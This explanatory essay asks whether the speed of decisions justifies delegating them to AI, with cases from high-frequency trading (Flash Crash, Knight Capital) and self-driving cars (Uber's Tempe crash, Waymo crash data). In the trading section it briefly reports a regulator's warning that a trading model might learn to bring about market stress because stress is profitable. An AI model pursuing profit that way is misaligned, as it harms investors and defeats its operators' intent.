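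In these races the algorithm decides whether to send an order, its price and size, and when to cancel it. No person approves each order or could veto it in time, so this is level 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. People choose the strategy, its capital and limits, and whether to connect it to the market at all. They usually have days or months to make these choices, so speed is no reason to hand them over to AI.

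### Whether the speed is needed

A pension fund that plans to hold a share for ten years does not need to buy it within microseconds. Market makers need that speed only because other traders, known as snipers, may trade on an old quote before it is updated. Snipers need it because they are racing the market makers and each other. Each trader has only as long to act as its fastest rival takes to respond, and that time shrinks as rivals buy better equipment.

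*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that the rules of exchanges cause the race for speed. Exchanges accept orders at any instant and process them one at a time. Even if every firm has identical equipment and sees the same public news at the same moment, one message has to be first, and its sender makes a profit. The paper's main evidence comes from two products that follow the same index of US shares, a future traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. Their prices move together almost perfectly over a minute but have almost no correlation over a millisecond, because news takes time to get from one market to the other. The resulting price gaps gave traders about a thousand chances to profit each day, worth about $75 million a year.

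The median price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Faster trading left less time to exploit each gap, but profit per unit traded hardly changed over those years. One company spent an estimated $300 million on a straighter cable between New York and Chicago, which cut the round-trip time for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made the cable obsolete.

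A small example shows why firms keep paying for speed. Anna, a market maker, offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01, and then news arrives that makes them worth £10.05. If Ben's order to buy arrives first, he gains £40 and she loses £40. If her cancellation arrives first, neither gains or loses. With equal equipment, each is first half the time, so Anna loses £20 per race on average, or £200 over ten races a day. A faster connection then goes on sale for £150 a day. If only one of them buys it, that trader wins every race. Their daily results would be as follows.

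| | Ben keeps the old connection | Ben buys the faster one |
|---|---|---|
| Anna keeps the old connection | Anna −£200, Ben +£200 | Anna −£400, Ben +£250 |
| Anna buys the faster one | Anna −£150, Ben £0 | Anna −£350, Ben +£50 |

Anna and Ben are each £50 better off buying the connection, whatever the other does, so both buy it. Their chances are then equal again, and each is £150 a day worse off than if neither had bought it. Anna also has to earn back £350 from her spread instead of £200. If she trades 100,000 shares a day with ordinary investors, they pay her an extra 0.35 pence per share to cover the cost of the race, up from 0.2 pence. In the formal model by Budish and colleagues, the race is also a prisoner's dilemma, and investors end up paying for it.

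Their remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carries out all possible trades at a single price. Anna's cancellation and Ben's order would normally arrive in the same interval, and the cancellation would take effect before any trade. A faster connection would help Ben only if the news came so near the end of the interval that his message got in and hers did not. If he is 100 microseconds faster and the interval lasts 100,000 microseconds, that happens for one piece of news in a thousand. Even if Anna failed to cancel, other traders who had seen the same news would compete with Ben on price rather than speed, and their bids would push the price towards £10.05.

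Even with the auctions, people could not make these decisions, because the tenth of a second between auctions is shorter than human reaction time. If the interval were several seconds, a person could perhaps keep up with one share, but not with the hundreds that one firm trades. This throughput problem could justify using algorithms even in a market with no speed races.

Batch auctions also have drawbacks. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) points out that traders have to wait and cannot be sure their orders will go through. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a long interval lets prices go out of date, while a short one leaves some sniping, so the best length is in between. Another remedy is to delay only the orders that could snipe, which gives market makers a tiny head start, according to *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*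 (2020). The US exchange IEX instead delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives the exchange itself time to reprice certain orders before a sniper can reach them.

Some European exchanges already hold frequent auctions alongside continuous trading. In April 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) documented a fall in continuous trading on public order books between 2022 and 2025, offset by closing auctions, frequent batch auctions and direct trading with large dealers. This suggests that many investors can do without continuous trading at least some of the time. However, firms can still race each other on speed in the continuous order books that run alongside the auctions.

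### Whether fast traders make trading cheaper

Defenders of high-frequency trading reply that it narrows spreads. A market maker who can correct a quote quickly takes less risk in posting it, and competition should pass some of that saving on to investors. There is good evidence for this. Aquilina and colleagues, who criticize the race, accept that the change from human to electronic trading lowered trading costs. They cite, among others, a study by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld that used the New York Stock Exchange's staged introduction of automatic quote updates in 2003. As large stocks received the updates, algorithmic trading in them increased and their spreads narrowed.

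However, most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come by the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. The fall is therefore evidence for replacing a person with a computer, but much weaker evidence for replacing a computer with one that is ten microseconds faster. Shkilko and Sokolov studied the effect of small speed advantages through a natural experiment. Heavy rain disrupts the microwave links between Chicago and New York, which temporarily removes the fastest firms' advantage. They found that trading costs fell when this happened.

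In theory, more speed could help or harm. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a model by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange lets market makers update stale quotes sooner but also exposes them to more sniping. In that model, spreads widen only when news arrives often compared with ordinary investors' orders. On the whole, the reply successfully defends automated market making but does little to justify the deadlines that automated traders now impose on one another.

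### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what happened in a joint report, which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length.

The market was already nervous when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts of the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders and others bought at first, but the high-frequency traders then began selling too, largely to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that 27,000 contracts changed hands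 in 14 seconds. Because the program tied its sales to volume, this trading back and forth made it sell faster, just as real demand would have, although few new buyers had arrived.

By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and offers to buy had dropped to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's safety mechanism then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The mutual fund's program kept selling until 2:51, even as the price rose. Individual shares took longer to recover, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

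Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When few offers were left at the best price, these firms tended to take the last of them and then trade at the next price, which moved the market against slower traders. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with adding to the imbalance by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year.

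The mutual fund company had no need to sell so quickly. According to the regulators, its previous sale of a similar size had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes. Someone had chosen the program and its settings under no time pressure, and an attentive person would have had time to switch it off during the 13 minutes when prices were falling. Other traders' faster decisions then turned the company's mistake into a crash.

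The five-second pause probably worked by interrupting the rush to sell and giving buyers' programs time to return, though this is not entirely clear. Five seconds is a very long time for an algorithm but barely enough for a person to understand a warning, so few people can have thought the situation over. An advisory committee to the regulators said the pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee was concerned five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

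### Price swings that are over before anyone notices

Much shorter swings are common. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 of them in US share prices between 2006 and 2011, or around a dozen every trading day. In each, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. Some lasted 25 milliseconds. The paper cites evidence that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate.

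"Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time" reports that the sizes of price swings follow a different statistical pattern when the swings last less than about a second, and proposes that in this range machines trade only with other machines. In the paper's model, the swings are caused by crowding. A very fast algorithm has to be simple, so it can look at only a few recent price movements. If it looks at the last m movements, each up or down, there are 2^(m+1) different strategies. With m = 3, 100 traders share 16 strategies, about six traders to each. Traders who have unknowingly chosen the same strategy all buy or sell together, so typical price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders, N, rather than to its square root as in a more varied market. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 then makes the swings 100 times larger instead of ten times.

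In 2013 the same group published a revised version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, which attracted wide attention. But their price data did not identify who was trading, so they could not confirm that machines had caused the swings by reacting to one another. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that in at least 60% of such swings, most of the price change came from a single order. A person could move the price this way by placing a large order when there were few offers on the other side.

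Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 swings in 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014, and 1,461 in a slightly different set of 100 in 2021. A third of the 2021 swings happened on one day, 28 January, when investors rushed to buy certain shares that others had bet against. The gap between buying and selling prices usually widened before a swing began. Henrichs and colleagues therefore think that many swings start when traders of any kind cancel their offers and leave a hole in the order book. On this account, the machines' speed is not the main cause, although it still leaves people no time to respond during a swing.

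### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its trading software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes what went wrong.

Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its staff installed new code on the servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the part of the program that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since.

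When trading began, the eighth server received customers' orders and kept sending out smaller ones without counting any as filled. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of other shares.

The SEC says that speed can turn a manageable error into an extreme event, and a clerk who made the same mistake by hand might have sent only a few dozen wrong orders before anyone noticed. But speed was not solely to blame, because Knight had plenty of warning. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", and the market did not open until 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. A second technician checking the installation could have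 found the missed server days earlier.

Once the losses began, senior staff saw a large position building in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could stop an order. If the position grew evenly, it passed the limit in the first second. Staff had to spot problems themselves on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits and ran late when trading was heavy. They tried to find the fault while the system was still trading, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

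Poor preparation caused the error, and speed made it expensive. Staff had ample time in the 45 minutes to disconnect the system, but they did not manage to diagnose the problem. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a system before investigating. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller incident in October 2011, when test data got into live trading, but had fixed only that specific problem. The firm later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, far less than it had lost in trading.

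### Circuit breakers, pre-trade limits and kill switches

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far. After the Flash Crash, US regulators introduced one that halted trading in a large company's shares if the price changed by 10% within five minutes, as InvestmentNews reported in *SEC, CFTC consider more rules to defuse 'flash crash'*. Starting in 2013, exchanges replaced it with price bands that move with the market and block trades outside them. A separate breaker stops trading in all US shares when the S&P 500 falls by 7%.

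A pre-trade limit blocks a broker's order before it reaches the exchange if, for example, the order is too large, duplicates another or would take the firm past its capital limit. The SEC had required brokers to have such controls since 2011, so Knight had failed to comply with an existing rule. A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and disconnects its software from the market. Either a person or another program can operate it.

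Circuit breakers respond to prices, so they miss errors that do not move prices much. The SEC mentions moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks that Knight traded by mistake. A breaker also halts trading whether an error or bad news caused the fall, and if the news is real the price will fall again when trading restarts. Breakers can deepen a fall if traders hurry to sell before the halt. In January 2016 China introduced a breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities then suspended the breaker.

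Pre-trade limits have a different weakness because each applies to only one firm. Ten firms can all stay within their limits and still sell the same shares at once. A poorly chosen limit can also miss the error it was meant to stop. Knight capped the prices of its orders, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including all 212 that caused the trouble.

A kill switch would have prevented most of Knight's losses, but the firm would still have owned whatever it had bought before someone pressed it. Using such switches widely also carries a risk, because a market maker's offers to buy and sell disappear from the order book when it disconnects. If many disconnect in the same minute, there may be no buyer near the last price even for an ordinary sell order. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short automatic pauses followed by an auction to restart trading, so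 that buyers and sellers return together.

### AI models in trading

Most of the programs in these episodes followed fairly simple rules. Newer AI systems learn strategies from data, and some can read news and company reports. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, warned that firms relying on similar models or data might take similar positions and then all sell in a crisis. The same crowding occurs in Johnson and colleagues' model, but on a faster timescale. The committee also said that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without anyone at the firm intending this.

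It will be hard to tell how close these warnings are to coming true. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still in the early stages of monitoring AI use and lacked much of the data they needed.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are also too slow for the races in the order book. They usually take at least a good fraction of a second to answer, long after a ten-microsecond race has ended. In trading, they are better suited to analysing news, making forecasts and helping to choose strategies, which people have always had time to do. Under the speed criterion, the simple, fast algorithm could therefore keep placing orders, but a far more capable model could not choose the strategy. Whether this arrangement is right depends on how good the model is and who bears the loss if it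 is wrong, neither of which can be determined from the speed of the decision.

### When competitors set the deadline

The need for speed justifies automation for a single market maker. If a person had to approve each cancellation, the firm would lose almost every race to withdraw outdated quotes before rivals trade against them. The firm cannot change its rivals' speed or the exchange's rules, so it has to automate or stop making markets.

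The claim is much weaker for the market as a whole, because in a race a machine's timely answer mainly benefits the firm that owns the machine. Ben's gain of £40 is Anna's loss. Some of this speed is useful because prices in Chicago and London need to stay in line, but nobody has shown that investors gain much when prices adjust in ten microseconds instead of a tenth of a second.

Anyone who justifies handing decisions to AI on grounds of speed therefore has to establish whether the deadline could be lengthened. Nobody can slow down a car crash to let the driver think, but exchanges and regulators can slow down a market, and they have months or years to decide whether to do it. If they keep continuous trading, they create millions of decisions that no person can make in time. Changing this may be difficult, since an exchange that acts alone could lose business, and Aquilina and colleagues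 note that the firms profiting from the race have good reason to defend it. Competition also shortens deadlines in other fields, often ones where no body like an exchange can change the rules.

Slower markets would still need algorithms. Suppose regulators required an auction every ten seconds, giving people time to respond. If AI should make only the decisions that are too fast for people, then people would have to take back decisions about individual orders. Firms would need many traders to watch thousands of shares, and investors would probably pay more to trade. Hardly anyone who objects to the race for microseconds is asking for a return to manual trading.

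## Self-driving vehicles

An exchange could give traders more time by changing its rules, but a driver's deadlines mostly come from physics, because a moving car needs a certain distance to stop. Handing fast decisions to AI therefore seems easier to justify in driving than in trading. However, people already drive without a machine's help, usually without anything going wrong, which makes the cases where they need it harder to identify.

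*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that human drivers in four US urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024. All three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. At that crash rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has one police-reported crash about every 20 years. The figure leaves out motorways and the many unreported crashes, but ordinary driving is not too fast for people. The case for full automation therefore rests mostly on lapses of attention and on accident rates.

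### Three layers of driving

In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving into three layers, which differ in how long the driver has to decide.

| Layer | Examples | Usual time to decide | Does the speed criterion permit delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Steering, braking | Under a second | Only when a driver would be too late |
| Manoeuvres | Overtaking, yielding | Seconds | Rarely |
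| Planning | Destination, route | Minutes or more | No |

The top row excludes steering corrections, even though they take well under a second, because a driver who is looking ahead sees a bend several seconds before turning the wheel. Anti-lock brakes pass the test. Cruise control fails it because drivers can hold a steady speed themselves, and they use cruise control because doing that is dull.

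At the middle layer, a driver who is unsure of a gap in the traffic can often wait for the next one. Waiting isn't always possible, for example when a slip road is ending or an oncoming lorry is getting closer, but even then an attentive driver usually has a few seconds to decide.

Route planning leaves plenty of time for a person to decide, so the speed criterion would allow a navigation system to suggest a route but would not allow a robotaxi to choose one without the passenger's approval. Hardly anyone seems to think robotaxi passengers should have to approve each turn, which counts slightly against the restrictive claim.

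A driverless car has to handle both control and manoeuvres all the time. The speed criterion supports a much more limited system, in which a person drives and the car intervenes only in the rare moments when the person would react too late.

### Reaction time and stopping distance

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

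d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres every second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 41.7 metres before braking, and a machine that takes 0.2 seconds travels 5.6 metres. If both then brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, each needs another 48 metres. The driver stops in about 90 metres and the machine in about 54.

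If a stationary obstacle comes into view 60 metres ahead, the machine stops six metres short of it, while the driver hits it at about 79 km/h. At 120 metres, both stop in time. At 30 metres, both hit it, but the machine first slows to about 70 km/h, while the driver has not yet begun to brake. At this initial speed, faster reactions therefore prevent a crash only when the obstacle appears between about 54 and 90 metres away.

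Attention and speed matter as much as reaction time. At 100 km/h, a driver who glances at a phone for two seconds travels an extra 56 metres, more than the 36 metres the machine saves by reacting faster. A driver can also make up for a slower reaction by driving more slowly. At 71 km/h, a person with a 1.5-second reaction time stops in 54 metres, the same distance as the machine at 100 km/h.

A crash in January 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate quick reactions from good judgement. A driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That may well be right for a driver who was also doing 17 mph, but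 a careful driver who saw the school and the row of parked cars might have been going more slowly.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking fits the speed criterion better than any other technology on the road. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued a rule in 2024 that will require it on new cars. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* sets out how such a system works:

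1. Sensors measure the distance to a vehicle or pedestrian ahead and how fast the gap is closing. If the gap is 30 metres and closes at 15 metres per second, a collision is two seconds away.
2. If a collision may be imminent, the system warns the driver with a sound and a visual signal.
3. If the driver does not respond, the system applies the brakes.
4. If the driver brakes too gently to avoid the crash, the system adds force.

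Emergency braking, like the ground collision avoidance system on fighter aircraft, gives the person a chance to respond first, so it loses part of the 36-metre advantage in the example above.

The evidence that emergency braking works is strong. NHTSA's *PARTS* reports that a data-sharing partnership between the regulator and carmakers found 49% fewer crashes in which cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front. The reduction was 55% for such crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries. The partnership got nearly the same answer when it used the mileage of individual vehicles instead of its usual method.

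Automatic emergency braking has also improved. In MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), which covers 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, the reduction rose from 46% for cars of model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for those of 2021 to 2023. The study counted all cars built with the system, whether or not it was on when they crashed, so it may understate the effect of a system that is on.

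Warnings alone do much less than automatic braking. CarExplore, an Australian motoring site, puts the reduction at 13% for cars that only warn the driver. The IIHS had earlier estimated 27%. With either figure, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many drivers respond too late or not at all even after an alarm, as the permissive claim requires.

The results for pedestrians and cyclists are disappointing. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the partnership, reports a reduction of only 9% in these crashes, although the IIHS had estimated 25 to 27% for pedestrians. One likely reason is darkness. According to NHTSA, 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, when both sensors and drivers see less, and a machine's reaction time of 0.2 seconds helps only after it has detected the person.

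Carmakers adopted automatic braking before the law required it. In 2016, 20 of them promised to put it on nearly all the passenger vehicles they sold in the United States, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so. The promise required little of the systems, which could qualify by cutting the car's speed by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph. Most deaths and injuries happen at higher speeds.

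The federal rule is much stricter. Cars will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians by day and night, and NHTSA expects this to save at least 362 lives a year. Large carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. In the press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026), NHTSA announced a proposal to move that date to September 2031 because current systems don't reliably avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The proposal is not yet final, and NHTSA is also asking for data on needless braking and the danger it causes.

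Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of insurers with consumer, medical and safety organisations, finds it odd that the government is delaying the emergency braking requirement while speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also have to brake by themselves. It has a point, because a car that cannot reliably detect a pedestrian at night is even more dangerous without a driver. But driverless cars carry many more sensors than ordinary cars, so their braking technology is not quite the same. The European Union has moved faster, and since July 2026 all new cars there have needed emergency braking that responds to pedestrians and cyclists.

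### Handing control back to the driver

A range of systems between emergency braking and driverless cars share the driving with a person. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into levels, which are separate from Sheridan and Verplank's ten. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains the three that matter here. At SAE Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch all the time. At Level 3, the person may stop watching in certain conditions but must take over when the car requests it. At Level 4, the car is driverless within set limits of place and weather.

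Sharing control lets people handle whatever the machine can't, but the IIHS warns that supervising a Level 2 system leads to fatigue and too much trust. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes an experiment on how such trust builds up. Twenty students drove with a cruise control that could brake only gently and alerted them when the car ahead was braking too hard for it to cope. The alert worked correctly in seven trials in a row. In the next trial, the car ahead braked hard without an alert, and the students responded significantly later because they had started waiting for the alert instead of watching the road.

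Inagaki also raises a problem that has no easy solution. If a lane-keeping system detects from the steering wheel that the driver has not been steering for a while, returning control might wake the driver, but it also puts someone who may be half asleep in charge of the car. Airline crews face similar handovers with far more training and more time, whereas a collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact.

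Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of handover times in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds between the request to take over and the driver's response. Averages for individual experiments ranged from under a second to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had practised. Many of these studies used sudden emergencies, which hurry people. In a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers who could take over in their own time took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

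Drivers may also still drive poorly once their hands are on the wheel. In 2013, Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time acted sooner but checked their surroundings less and braked more. In another simulator study, by Merat and colleagues, drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize.

UN Regulation No. 157, which the European Union, Japan and many other countries apply, sets a minimum notice based on these findings. It covers automated lane-keeping, a Level 3 system that may now operate at up to 130 km/h. When the car can no longer continue by itself, it must request a takeover and keep driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop safely, but it must first wait at least ten seconds after the request, except after a serious failure. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in that time. If a collision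 is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

Level 3 therefore divides the work almost exactly according to the speed criterion, with the machine handling anything that cannot wait ten seconds and the person handling the rest. Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time, though it would have been too short for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study. The weakness is that the person has not been paying attention, so they make the slow decisions knowing less about the traffic than someone who had been driving all along.

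### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's self-driving equipment, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

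| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle but predicts that she will stay out of the car's way |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as unknown and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is likely, and a one-second block on emergency action begins |
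| 0.2 | The block ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The car first detected her from about 110 metres away, while travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). By the stopping-distance formula, a person with a 1.5-second reaction time could have stopped from that speed within 54 metres of seeing her, so the car had far more time than it needed. It was dark, and nobody can be sure how early a driver would have noticed her, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

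The software wasted that time because of how Uber had designed it. It did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving steadily into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second block to prevent violent braking for false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to handle real emergencies during that second, which left the fastest decision to a person, who reacts more slowly than the software. If even the hardest braking could not prevent a crash after that second, the car would only slow gently and sound an alarm. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

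The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, mostly at a phone streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave this inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing little to keep its operators alert. A few months before the crash, the company had cut its crews from two people per car to one. Cameras inside the cars could have shown what the remaining person was doing.

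### Crash rates of driverless cars

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco area and Los Angeles. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 183 instead of about 1,024), and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (3 instead of 58).

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with federal regulators. For human drivers it uses police records from the same areas, excluding motorways. It raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Each step is reasonable, but together they make a large difference. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and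 colleagues put it at 1.27. Much of the gap is probably due to geography, since Teoh and colleagues cover the wider urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the crowded centre.

In an independent check, Teoh and colleagues read the reports on 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles between 2021 and 2024 and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. For crashes with injuries the difference was 81%, almost the same as the company's own result. The close overall agreement between two quite different methods is reassuring, though they differ on San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes of all severities. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that this lower figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting.

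The types of crash give some idea of why the cars do better. For crashes with injuries, Waymo gives the following counts.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist hit | 65 | 9 | −86% |

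Waymo's cars have almost no single-vehicle crashes, which typically happen when a driver is drunk, asleep, distracted or going too fast. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh explains that the cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as the researchers know, don't speed. Rear-end crashes fell least, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars struck another vehicle from behind only twice, 91% less often than human drivers, while other vehicles struck them from behind 13 times.

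None of this evidence measures the value of fast reactions on their own. A 2022 Waymo study came closer. It simulated a small set of real fatal crashes, replacing one of the drivers with either Waymo's software or a model of a sober, constantly attentive person. The model human avoided 62.5% of the crashes and the software avoided 75%. If these figures are typical, most of the software's benefit comes from constant attention, and a smaller part comes from being quicker or more skilful than an attentive person.

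Critics have several fair objections to the data:

- The human average includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers. As Teoh and colleagues say, beating it does not make a car "safe", and it says little about how the cars compare with a sober, careful driver.
- Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so fewer people could get hurt. This cannot explain why there were fewer crashes in the first place.
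- Judging from a short description whether someone would have called the police is subjective.
- Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The results may not carry over to snow, country lanes or motorways.
- Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates.

Deaths are too rare to compare yet. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and would have about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's cars had none in the study, but that is weak evidence that they are less likely to be in fatal crashes. Waymo accepts that even its present mileage is too small for a reliable comparison of deaths.

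Crash rates can also miss bad behaviour that happens not to hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal and dangerous. A fault in shared software affects every car in the fleet, whereas a human driver who makes the same mistake endangers the children at one bus stop. However, one update can also correct the fault in every car.

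### Remote assistance

Driverless cars still depend on people for some decisions. When one of Waymo's cars meets something unusual, such as a road closure it can't interpret, it can contact a member of staff, who looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. The car's software keeps control of the steering and brakes and can reject the suggestion. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person works the controls directly. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators separate the two in their crash data. Until that happens, outsiders will find it hard to tell how much of the driving people do.

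Delay prevents remote staff from handling emergencies. Suppose the picture takes a quarter of a second to arrive, the person needs 1.5 seconds to react and the command takes another quarter of a second to return. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres before it receives the command, compared with 21 metres before a driver on board reacts. This assumes that the remote person was already watching. Someone who has just joined must first work out what is going on, which the takeover studies suggest takes at least several seconds. Remote staff can therefore help with manoeuvres and planning while the car waits or moves slowly, but they can't do much about a child running into the road.

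An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows why it can matter which decisions are handed to AI. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. The software had to make the decision to brake, but it could have waited for a person to look at the cameras before moving again, although the car would have blocked a lane in the meantime. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business.

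Sending a self-driving car's decisions to a person works only if someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead signal as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, but they sometimes asked staff to confirm this. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. Cars stood still in junctions and added to the congestion until Waymo suspended the service.

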